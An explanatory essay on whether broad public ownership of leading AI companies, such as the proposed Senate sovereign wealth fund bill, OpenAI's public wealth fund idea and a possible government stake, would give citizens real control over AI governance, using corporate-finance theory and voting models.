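# Would broad ownership of AI change how it is governed?

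## What an ownership stake contains

Broad ownership means that many people each hold a small stake, directly or through a fund. In 2026 a US Senate bill, the AI company OpenAI and President Donald Trump all floated some form of it for the firms that build the most advanced AI systems, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The bill would attach votes to the public's shares. OpenAI promised citizens returns but did not mention votes in the passage on a public wealth fund that Noema quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

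In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) treat the debate as one about democracy and ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" in what a handful of companies do. A share may give its holder a say or only a payment, depending on the rights attached to it, and a company can separate those rights quite easily.

### The rights inside a share

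In *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making in Corporate Governance*, a review of 184 studies, Del Sordo and Zattoni (2025) describe company ownership as two rights. One is the right to residual income, meaning whatever remains after the firm has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. This can be called the cash-flow right, and it entitles an owner to a share of the firm's profits or of its sale value. The other is the right to influence the firm's decisions. This can be called the control right, and it lets an owner take or block decisions, mainly by voting, electing directors or vetoing.

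An ordinary share carries both a financial claim and a vote. Its holder receives a dividend when the directors declare one, and part of the price if somebody buys the company. Shareholders vote to elect the directors and to approve a few large changes, such as mergers. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, they have no right to manage a listed company day to day, direct its policy or set pay.

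Shareholders have two further rights, both to information, that matter for oversight. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and Delaware law, under which many large US firms are incorporated, lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain books and records. Neither rule generally requires an AI company to show its shareholders how an unreleased model did in a safety test.

Owners can usually sell their stakes, too. In *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, Edmans and Holderness (2017) count the right to sell as a defining feature of private property. They also treat selling as a way to discipline managers, who have a reason to perform well if they expect a large shareholder to sell when they perform badly. A citizen whose stake is held in a public fund would normally be unable to sell it.

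Suppose a firm has 100 shares and pays out a yearly profit of $1 million. If a public fund holds 50 shares without votes and the founders hold 50 shares with one vote each, the fund collects $500,000 a year but cannot remove any directors. Now suppose the founders hold only 10 shares, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 90, with one vote each. The founders collect $100,000 a year but cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, so they can fill the whole board. Lawyers call this second arrangement dual-class shares.

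Companies have separated voting power from claims to cash flow for a century. When Dodge Brothers, the car maker, issued stock in 1925, four-fifths of the common shares and all of the preferred shares had no vote for directors. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, calculated that the investment bank Dillon Read controlled this $130 million company through voting shares worth less than $2.25 million. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, cite a sample of dual-class firms in which insiders held a median of 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the common-stock claims to cash flow. A chain of companies has the same effect. Someone who owns half of a firm that owns half of a second firm that owns half of a third can control the third with 12.5% of its cash-flow rights.

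Such a gap changes the incentives of the people in control. Bebchuk and colleagues model a controller who must choose between project X and a more valuable project Y, where X gives the controller a benefit B that the other owners do not share. The controller will pick X whenever Y's extra value is less than B × (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the controller's fraction of the cash-flow rights. If B is 3% of the value of X, a controller with half of the cash-flow rights rejects Y if it is worth less than 3% more than X. A controller with a tenth of the rights rejects Y if it is worth less than 27% more. Bebchuk and colleagues had family conglomerates largely in mind, but the same arithmetic would apply to a founder who values being first to release a model.

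OpenAI has split the two rights in a more unusual way. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special Class N share, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". These powers are in addition to the rights that come with its ordinary equity.

### Ownership without control

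Owners can lose control even when every share has a vote. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this the theme of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which underlies most later writing on the separation of ownership from control. Means had published the core of the argument the year before, distinguishing interests in an enterprise from powers over it. He gave the example of a child who inherits a business and owns it while a guardian controls it.

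Means then sorted the 200 largest US corporations at the end of 1929 by who could, in practice, choose the board. Managers with no important stake controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Another 21% were controlled through a legal device such as non-voting stock or a chain of holding companies. Holders of half or more of the stock controlled only 11%. He admitted that many of the classifications were careful guesses.

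The Pennsylvania Railroad is the clearest example of how managers came to pick their own bosses. Its largest stockholder had 0.34% of the stock, and its twenty largest had 2.7% between them. A small stockholder could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, a form that handed his vote to a committee. Management appointed the committee and the committee elected the directors, so the managers could "virtually dictate their own successors".

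However, Edmans and Holderness later reported that 96% of US corporations in one study had at least one shareholder with 5% or more, and they doubt that a firm with a million owners of one share each could survive. Under the AI proposals, a public fund with a large stake would have voting power at the annual meeting that the railroad's stockholders never had. It is harder to know whether citizens could direct the fund.

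Owners are also limited in how they can use the control they have. No contract foresees everything, so somebody must hold what economists call residual control rights, the rights to decide in circumstances the contract does not cover. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, observe that investors could in principle keep all of these rights but lack the knowledge to use them, which is why they hired a manager. Most of the discretion therefore ends up with managers. This probably applies strongly to AI companies, where a new model may turn out to have abilities that nobody planned for and few outsiders can judge.

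### Free riding

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a citizen owns $1,000 of it. She spends ten hours reading its reports and pressing its directors to drop a bad project. They drop it, and the company's value rises by 1%, or $5 billion. Her share of the gain is $10, or $1 an hour, and the rest goes to owners who did no work. An investor with a 5% stake would have gained $250 million from the same ten hours.

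The example overstates her expected gain because it assumes she succeeds. If her chance of changing anything is one in a thousand, her expected gain is one cent. And if she spends the ten hours on a danger that falls mostly on people outside the company, the share price may not rise at all. Most people in her position sensibly free ride, leaving oversight to others because their own stakes are too small to justify the effort.

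Shleifer and Vishny compare small investors with voters, for whom learning about the candidates may not be worth the effort. A public fund solves only part of this problem. It could hire a hundred analysts at $200,000 a year each for about six cents a year per US resident. But somebody must still oversee the analysts and whoever gives them orders, and each citizen has as weak a reason to do that as a small investor has to watch a company.

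The stock market often fails to provide this oversight through takeovers. In principle, an outsider can buy a badly run firm cheaply, replace its managers and profit. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) explains why shareholders may not sell. Suppose a share is worth $80 under the present managers and would be worth $100 under the buyer, who offers $90. Each small shareholder reasons that his decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds, and that if it does succeed, he is better off with a $100 share than with $90. So he does not sell. The buyer has to offer close to $100, which leaves too little profit to make the bid worthwhile.

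### Who holds which right in each form

Ownership can be spread through many legal forms, and the law divides the two rights differently in each. Del Sordo and Zattoni place worker cooperatives at one end and conventional private companies at the other, because a cooperative's members have both rights in full. Profit-sharing gives workers a share of the profits but no say in how the firm is run. Codetermination, which is strongest in Germany, gives workers a legal right to elect some of a firm's directors without owning shares.

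An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, is a US retirement trust that holds the employer's shares for its workers. The workers have the cash-flow right and usually collect the money when they retire or leave. The company's board usually picks the trustee, who votes the shares. Under pass-through voting, the people for whom a trust or fund holds shares decide how it votes them. ESOPs must allow this on every issue in listed companies, but only on a few major events in unlisted ones. Del Sordo and Zattoni note research suggesting that plans with small rewards and no real power can frustrate workers and leave the firm's results unchanged or even worse.

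A cooperative belongs to its workers, customers or suppliers, and each member usually has one vote regardless of how much capital they put in. In a worker cooperative, members share the surplus, often according to hours or pay. A customer cooperative typically refunds the surplus to members in proportion to their purchases. The same people hold both the cash-flow and control rights, and they generally cannot sell their membership at a market price.

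Mutuals are banks and insurers owned by their customers, with no outside shareholders. The customers elect the board. They rarely receive a dividend in the ordinary sense, because the surplus goes into reserves, lower premiums or better interest rates. They normally lose their stake when they close their account or their policy ends.

A public fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for citizens. The cash-flow right can reach people directly. For example, the Alaska Permanent Fund paid a dividend of $1,000 per Alaskan in 2025, according to the summary of the Senate bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The vote stays with whoever runs the fund. Lichtenberg described the bill as granting ordinary Americans voting rights, but a commission of seven presidential nominees would use the votes, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in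 *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. They own the cooperative but no part of the AI company that trains on the data. Their cash-flow right is a share of any fees the cooperative earns, and their control right covers access to the data. Once a developer has trained a model under a licence, the members have only the power over that model that the licence gives them.

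### What there is to govern

Governing an AI system involves decisions made from well before the system exists until long after the public starts to use it. Developers choose the training data, the amount of computing power, and which abilities to aim for or avoid. They decide when and to whom to release the model, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone run it. They also set how much staff time and computing power go to safety, and which uses to permit, such as surveillance or the choice of military targets. Finally, they decide whether to pay profits to owners or invest them in the next model.

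A right to cash flows alone gives its holder a share of the pay-outs but no say in how the company is run, and the directors set the dividend. It may still affect governance indirectly. In July 2026, news came out of very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Axios, in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), pointed out that the government would then have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The stake would change the regulator's incentives without changing who makes the company's decisions.

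Whether broad ownership changes any of this depends on three things. One is which decisions the owners vote on. A vote on a merger is a real power, but it does little for an owner who wants a say in whether the company releases a dangerous model.

Another test is how much risk the firm takes. Ordinary shareholders can lose no more than their stake, but a serious accident might do far more harm than that to people other than the firm's owners, workers and customers. If the whole population owned the shares, many of the people exposed to the harm would also be owners. They might prefer more caution, though their interest in dividends could weaken that preference.

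The last test is how well owners oversee managers, including whether they notice self-dealing, resist excessive pay and dismiss poor managers. Broad owners may do this badly because each can free ride on the others' efforts. An ESOP's members, however, work inside the firm they own and see things that a distant stockholder would not.

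## The case for public voting shares in AI companies

If citizens received only dividends from AI companies, the present owners would still decide which models to build and when to release them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argues that the public should have votes as well as money. Millions of writers, artists, programmers and ordinary people produced the data used to train the models, most without giving permission or being paid, so he thinks the public already has a claim on the result. He also objects that a few unelected executives are making decisions that could cost people their jobs and might end in catastrophe if AI systems came to act independently of humans. He argues that voting shares would let the government block decisions that hurt people and push for ones that help them.

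The claim about training data supports a payment at least as well as a vote. A songwriter can ask for royalties when somebody copies a song, but not for a seat on the publisher's board. The case for votes therefore depends mainly on the argument about power, and Sanders seems to agree. In an interview in Newsday (2026), he said the public needed "a significant seat at the table" and described offers of 5% of the companies' profits as a way to "buy off the public".

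Wilkins and Tucker reach a similar view by a different argument. They point out that the US government is already becoming a shareholder, with very little public debate. The Commerce Department took 10% of the chip maker Intel as it retired a Biden-era grant, and the Trump administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen other companies. Administration officials justified the Intel stake on grounds of national security and a better return for taxpayers. Wilkins and Tucker think the public should debate what such stakes are for. They cite Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, where public owners have used their position to limit the movement of jobs abroad.

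### What the Senate bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026, without a co-sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

The bill would make each company pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the public exactly 50% of the company's equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including shares to pay its staff, it would owe the fund a matching number.

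The fund would receive every class of stock in the same proportions as the existing owners, which matters a great deal where founders hold shares with extra votes. In the earlier dual-class example, the founders' 10 shares carried ten votes each and outvoted 90 ordinary shares. Under the bill, the company would issue the fund 10 shares of the founders' kind and 90 ordinary ones. The fund would then cast 190 of the 380 votes, and the founders 100, or about 26%. Read literally, the rule would also apply to OpenAI's Class N share, which lets the OpenAI Foundation choose almost the whole board, although it is hard to see how two holders would divide that power.

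Any corporation or partnership would owe the tax once it received more than $200 million a year from AI. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines AI to include AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and AI models whose training used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Chip makers and robot builders, as well as model developers, would therefore hand over half their stock.

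Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the fund would take half of the AI business only. After the split, the AI company could not lend to, own shares in, share directors with or enter a joint venture with a non-AI business, and no firm with another line of business could own the AI company. Read strictly, this last rule would force a cloud-computing company to give up its stake in an AI developer.

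#### Who would cast the votes

The bill's text supports the account from Sanders's office, not the press reports that ordinary Americans would get votes. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would "exercise all voting and governance rights" that came with the shares. Citizens would not vote at company meetings or elect the commissioners, and the bill contains no procedure for citizens to instruct the commissioners.

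The President would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders supply. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for the chair and for the members representing labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would list candidates for the vice-chair and for the members with experience in privacy and in managing large public funds. Both leaders normally come from the majority party in their chamber, and the other party's senior committee members would only have to be consulted, and only on five of the seven seats, although Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. The minority party's main protection is that no more than four commissioners may belong to one party.

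Commissioners would serve for five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing protections of this kind since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss them anyway. Commissioners could not own stock in the companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving.

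The commission would have to use its votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. Sanders had promised the public equal representation on the boards, but the bill doesn't guarantee any particular number of seats.

Company law normally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders, who can sue a director who doesn't. Under the bill, a director representing the fund could vote to delay a profitable model for the sake of public safety, even at the company's expense, and nobody could successfully sue over it. This may matter more for AI governance than the fund's votes as a shareholder, because a board can delay a release without asking the shareholders.

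Every quarter, the commission would publish its vote on each matter. Once a year, it would report the main positions its directors had taken, leaving out confidential company information. Citizens who disliked the record could do little until the next congressional or presidential election.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. It says an annual dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

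Nobody would be entitled to that sum, though. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Congress would still have to pass the appropriation and decide how to divide the money among direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars any pay-out that would require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the companies' dividends to supply the money, and that he concedes many AI firms are not profitable. A company must pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. If they paid out 1% of their value instead, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

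A commission under pressure to deliver $1,000 might vote for higher dividends even if that meant less safety work. Critics object more broadly that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profit (Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, 2026).

### What the polls measured

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported in July that nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. Of the 849 who read that "a Senator" had proposed the transfer, 21% strongly supported it and 48% somewhat supported it. Among the other 841, whose question named Sanders, 64% were in favour. The five-point gap is about as large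 as chance could produce in samples of this size.

Support for the proposal varied by party. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported it when it was attributed to an unnamed senator. Republican support was 48% when it was attributed to Sanders.

The question did not mention votes, board seats or a commission, so it measured support for owning the companies, not for controlling them. Respondents also had no "don't know" option. In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it found to pose a risk, which is closer to control but would not require the government to own shares.

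Other polls suggest support for ownership is fairly soft. CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people, showing them short arguments for and against each. Policies on jobs and training kept significantly more support than those on ownership and governance (*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, 2026). The nonprofit JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans wanted everyone to benefit directly from AI companies' wealth, but most groups preferred cash from a tax on AI profits, and only the youngest leaned towards public stakes and similar measures. A CNBC poll also found voters wary of government ownership in companies (listed in Opinion Today, July 2026).

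### Why small owners might choose less harm

Economists have offered a reason to expect that public votes would make AI companies behave better, though the idea's popularity is not evidence that they would. The argument starts from the fact that a company's conduct can harm large and small owners equally, while large owners profit more from it.

The economist John Roemer made this argument in the 1990s as part of a plan to spread the ownership of firms among all citizens. He was concerned with "public bads", such as pollution, which raise profits but harm everybody. Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, restates the model, which Roemer put in an endnote to *A Future for Socialism* (1994). In the model, a household's wellbeing is *y* − *kB*², where *y* is its income, *B* is the amount of pollution and *k* measures how much pollution hurts. Its income is a wage plus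 a fraction α of all profits. Wages and profits both rise with pollution, but by less and less.

The household wants pollution to rise until one more unit would do as much harm as it adds to the household's income. A household with a larger α gains more from that unit and so prefers a higher level. In the simpler case where pollution adds nothing to wages and each unit adds a fixed amount *p* to profits, the household's preferred level is α*p*/2*k*, so a household with a hundred times the shares wants a hundred times the pollution. Roemer concluded that if political power follows wealth, a society with very unequal ownership will permit more pollution than an equal one.

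*Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) models a decision made by shareholders rather than through politics. A firm can carry out a project that reduces harm at a cost of *c*, which its owners bear in proportion to their shares. The project is worth *b* to each of the *N* people in society, including those who own nothing. An owner with a fraction α of the firm pays α*c* and gains *b*, and so supports the project if *b*/*c* is greater than α and is indifferent if they are equal.

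Society as a whole gains if *Nb* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *b*/*c* is greater than 1/*N*. Someone who owns exactly 1/*N* of the firm therefore supports the same projects that benefit society. Larger owners reject some of these projects because they pay more than 1/*N* of the cost. People who own less than 1/*N*, or nothing, support some wasteful projects because they pay less than 1/*N* of the cost.

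A project passes if holders of more than half of the shares vote for it. If the owners are ranked from the smallest stake to the largest, the weighted median owner is the one whose shares bring the running total past half. Neither the smaller owners nor the larger ones have a majority without this owner, so the firm adopts exactly the projects this owner wants.

Spreading a firm's shares more evenly usually lowers the weighted median owner's stake, but it can raise it. Kwok and colleagues give the example of six owners with 7%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 33%. The weighted median owner holds 20%. If the largest owner gives 6 percentage points to the smallest, the weighted median falls to 15%, and the firm accepts more projects. If the same 6 points go to the owner with 20%, that owner remains the weighted median owner, now with 26%, and becomes harder to persuade. Giving shares to people who had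 none never raises the weighted median, which is encouraging for a plan that would give stakes to everybody.

They also apply the model to a whole country in which the owners of each firm have equal stakes. If a tenth of the population owned all the shares, with each owner holding an equal stake in every firm, firms would adopt a project only if its total benefit was more than ten times its cost. If each owner instead held shares in only one firm in ten, the benefit would have to exceed a hundred times the cost. Spreading wealth evenly would therefore achieve little if each firm still had only a few owners.

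Kwok and colleagues have not tested the model's prediction. They suggest checking whether small owners vote for environmental projects more often than large owners of the same firm.

### A safety measure put to a vote

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could hold back a model for extra testing, at a cost of $10 billion. The testing would lower the chance of an accident by one in a thousand. The accident would cost each of the 340 million people in the US $50,000, so the testing is worth $50 to each of them. That adds up to $17 billion for the country, which is more than the testing costs, so a social planner would order it.

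| Owner | Cost to this owner | Gain | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of 5% | $500 million | $50 | Against |
| Investor with $10,000 of stock | $100 | $50 | Against |
| Citizen, if citizens own the whole company equally | $29.41 | $50 | For |
| Citizen, if citizens own half of it equally | $14.71 | $50 | For |
| Person with no shares | $0 | $50 | For |

The dividing line is a $5,000 stake, which is one part in 200 million of this company, because $50 is the same fraction of $10 billion. Even a fairly modest private investor would side with the billionaire, so a company could have millions of ordinary shareholders and still reject the testing.

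If citizens held 51% of the shares in equal stakes, and ten or so large investors held the rest, each citizen would pay $15 towards the testing and gain $50. The weighted median owner would be a citizen, so the measure would pass.

If citizens instead held exactly 50% and ten investors held 5% each, every citizen would still be in favour, but they would not have a majority. An investor with 5% would become the weighted median owner, and the measure would pass only if it were worth more than $500 million to each person.

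The Senate bill would give the public exactly half the votes. The fund could defeat any resolution that needed a majority, such as one approving a merger with a reckless rival, but it could not pass a safety resolution if every private owner voted against it. In practice it would often win, because some private owners would abstain and a single shareholder voting with the fund could break the tie. Still, if the bill is meant to let the public push for good decisions as well as block bad ones, 50% plus one share would be much safer.

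Citizens who owned half of the stock could also be too cautious by the model's own standard. Suppose the testing still cost $10 billion but were worth only $20 to each person, or $6.8 billion in total. Each citizen would want it, because they would gain $20 and pay only $14.71, while private owners paid the other half of the cost.

The table also shows that people without shares want the most safety, since they pay nothing for it. Giving citizens shares therefore makes them slightly less cautious, so any benefit comes from the votes attached to the shares.

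### Challenges to the theory

Rowthorn (1996) commented on Roemer's argument in *Would Economic Democracy Decrease the Amount of Public Bads?*, and Yunker later developed a full alternative model. Yunker accepts Roemer's algebra but thinks his model leaves out too much of the economy. In Roemer's model, households do not choose how much to work, no production function links pollution to output, and an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich household as to a poor one.

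Yunker adds these features and finds that owning more shares can raise or lower the level of pollution a household prefers. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, a standard textbook case, shares have no effect. Permitting more pollution there raises wages and profits by the same percentage, and so raises every household's income by that percentage. Rich and poor households in this economy value a 1% rise in income equally, so they all prefer the same amount of pollution. In a more general version, large shareholders want more pollution under some assumptions and less under others. The direction depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another, and how willing households are to trade income for leisure or a cleaner environment.

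Much of the disagreement depends on how much rich people would pay for safety. In the example above, the holder of 5% has $50 billion of stock and would lose $500 million, or 1% of it, from the testing. Kwok and colleagues' model would value the testing at $50 for this person, as for everyone else. That seems reasonable if an accident would cost everyone the same amount of money. But if the accident threatened people's lives, someone with $50 billion might gladly give up 1% of it to reduce the risk, and large owners might then be more cautious than small ones.

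Another difficulty is that shareholders also take part in politics. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) models a country in which citizens first vote, with one vote each, on a subsidy for firms that do something useful to the public. Firms then decide how much of it to do, either by maximising profit or by following their shareholders' votes, with one vote per share.

If the subsidy works perfectly, shareholders' votes don't change how firms behave. Suppose citizens want a level of safety testing that profit-seeking firms would reach with a subsidy of $100 an hour. If shareholders make the firms behave as though each hour were worth $30 to them, citizens will vote for a subsidy of only $70. The firms do the same amount of testing in both cases. Politicians can also openly oppose this kind of shareholder influence. Döttling and colleagues cite bills in 37 US states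 against investment on environmental, social and governance grounds, and 22 states have adopted such laws.

Shareholder votes make a difference if public policy is wasteful. The European Union's renewable energy subsidies, for example, also reward burning wood, which environmentalists say does a lot of harm. A subsidy for AI safety might similarly pay for paperwork. Shareholders who want actual safety improvements can then use their votes to get more of them with less waste.

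Shareholder votes reflect what the holder of the typical voting share wants, which may not be what the typical citizen wants. One vote per share favours the wealthy, though this is partly offset because large owners also bear more of the costs. The gap between shareholders' votes and citizens' preferences widens if few people own stock, if small owners do not vote, or if some shares carry extra votes.

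An equal public stake would narrow that gap, and Döttling and colleagues give a reason to let a commission vote the whole stake as a block. Pass-through voting would prevent a fund's managers from ignoring citizens, but it would also split the block of votes that gives small investors their influence. If the public held half of the company and 60% of citizens wanted the extra testing, they would cast only 30% of all votes for it. A commission that followed the majority would cast the full 50% for it.

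The result about politics is harder for supporters of the bill to answer. The President, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker would choose the commissioners, and they also have a large part in making the country's AI laws. They could pass strict rules without owning any stock, and if they didn't want strict rules, they would probably choose commissioners who would leave the companies alone. The best reply is that directors can learn about a dangerous model before its release, while a legislature may hear of it afterwards and take years to act. Five-year terms might also keep cautious commissioners in place after a change of government. So voting shares look most useful where the government is willing to restrain AI companies but does not know enough to do it well.

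### What the model assumes

The owners in Kwok and colleagues' model know what each project is worth, whereas most citizens would leave it to others to find out. A citizen with an equal share of the public's half would gain about $35 on balance if the extra testing went ahead. But if the testing lowered the chance of an accident by one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its benefit to her would be five cents, less than her share of the cost, and she should oppose it. Experts' estimates of AI risks differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

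The model also spreads the harm evenly across the population. Suppose instead that the accident would harm only 3.4 million people, 1% of the population, and the testing were worth $5,000 to each of them. The total benefit would still be $17 billion, but the other 99% would each pay $14.71 for no benefit and would vote against the testing. Broad ownership would therefore not protect a minority whom an AI system put at risk.

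People abroad have no vote. Kwok and colleagues note that the relevant society is everyone the pollution reaches, so they expect their result to apply less to carbon dioxide than to soot, which stays closer to its source. Suppose the testing were worth $5 to each of 8 billion people, or $40 billion in total. An American citizen who paid $14.71 for a gain of $5 would oppose it. Foreign shareholders unaffected by the harm would oppose every such measure, since they would pay part of the cost and get no benefit.

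Competition between AI companies could weaken the case further. If a rival were likely to cause four-fifths of the same harm anyway, testing at one company would be worth $10 to each citizen instead of $50, and citizens would vote it down. A public fund that owned half of every major AI company could in principle solve this by requiring all of them to test. But the Senate bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rivals. The clause protects customers from a cartel, but it might also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. The fund would also have no votes in companies abroad.

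Above all, the people who bear the cost and the harm in the model vote themselves. Under the bill, seven commissioners would vote for them, and their votes would depend on what they counted. A commissioner who looked only at the fund's returns would see the extra testing as a $5 billion loss and vote no. One who counted the benefits to citizens would see a $17 billion gain for the same $5 billion. The bill lists both public safety and financial solvency as goals and leaves the commissioners to decide how much weight to give each.

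## The case for a stake without votes, and the case for no stake

Some people who want the public to share in AI's profits would not give a commission any votes. They would pay citizens and leave control of the companies unchanged. Others think the government should own no part of an AI company and should tax and regulate the industry instead.

### Proposals to pay the public

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund as part of a set of industrial policy ideas that it calls "early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). According to the passages quoted in Noema, the fund would give every citizen, including those with no money in financial markets, a stake in the growth AI brings. It would hold long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies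 to work out where the first assets would come from.

The case for such a fund is mainly about income. Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, argues that wealth will go to those who "own the robots" as machines do more of the work, and notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares. OpenAI treats the dangers of AI separately, as a matter for regulation, technical safeguards and new public institutions. On this view, citizens need a share of the profits because their wages may shrink, but they already have a government to make the rules.

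Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere proposed a way to fill such a fund. Companies above a certain size would pay an annual tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If the shares were newly issued and the fund never sold any, it would own 4.9% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and just over half after 28. A fund that large would soon face the question of whether its shares should carry votes.

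Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more tentative. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists nine kinds of policy that outside experts had suggested, and includes public funds with AI stakes only among those for a future of dramatic job losses. Anthropic did not adopt the ideas, but it noted that government investment could influence how the AI industry behaves as well as spread its wealth, which is close to Bernie Sanders's reasoning.

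In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended investment accounts for all working-age Americans, starting with young people entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. The government could put shares in AI companies into these accounts, but Anthropic did not specify who would vote the shares. It wants the accounts to start while unemployment is still around 5%, because savings need years to grow. It named AI wealth funds only as a possibility if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and said it was not ready to advocate any specific policy for that case.

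#### The talks about 5% of OpenAI

Altman told Sanders in June that he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was discussing voluntary stakes at the time. He said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that the government would pay no cash for the shares.

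At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the 5% stake would be worth about $125 for each US resident. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, the rate in the Senate bill, each person would get about $6 a year. Alaska set its payment for 2026 at $1,200. Stakes in the other developers would raise the figure, but a 5% stake in the industry would still pay a tenth of what a 50% stake would.

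A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the administration had made little progress on the national wealth fund Trump first floated in February 2025. No agreement with OpenAI appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### How the government must vote its Intel shares

The US government's 2025 deal with Intel is the nearest precedent for a stake without influence. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, the Commerce Department would pay the company $8.87 billion, most of it from a grant it had already awarded, for up to 433 million shares. It would get 275 million shares at once, while the other 159 million would stay in escrow until Intel received money for a separate programme to make secure chips.

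Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). But the filing shows that the Commerce Department received ordinary shares, which carry votes, and promised to vote for every director Intel's board nominates and every proposal it recommends, and against everything else.

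The exceptions are that the department may vote freely on anything that would breach the agreement, end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, or seriously hinder Intel in keeping its side of the deal. It also never has to cast a vote that would break the law. It has no board seat and no special right to information.

A promise to vote with the board strengthens managers against other shareholders, while a stake without votes does not. Intel (2026) reported that holders of 3.97 billion shares took part in its annual meeting in May. Suppose a shareholder's proposal needed a majority of those shares and the board opposed it. If the government's shares had no votes, the proposal would need a majority of the other shares. If all 433 million government shares voted against it, it would need 56% of the others. If the department had received only the first 275 million, it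 would need about 54%.

Shareholders put forward three proposals at that meeting, on Intel's exposure to China, checks on human rights, and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. The board opposed all three, and none passed, according to Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Proxy filing summary*. So unless one of the exceptions applied, the US government had to vote against the proposal on Intel's exposure to China.

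The government does have leverage over one decision. For five years, the department can buy another 241 million shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of the business that makes chips for other companies. That would be expensive for the other shareholders if the market price were well above $20. A contract can therefore give an owner power over one strategic choice without any vote, and an AI company could accept a similar penalty for, say, closing its safety team.

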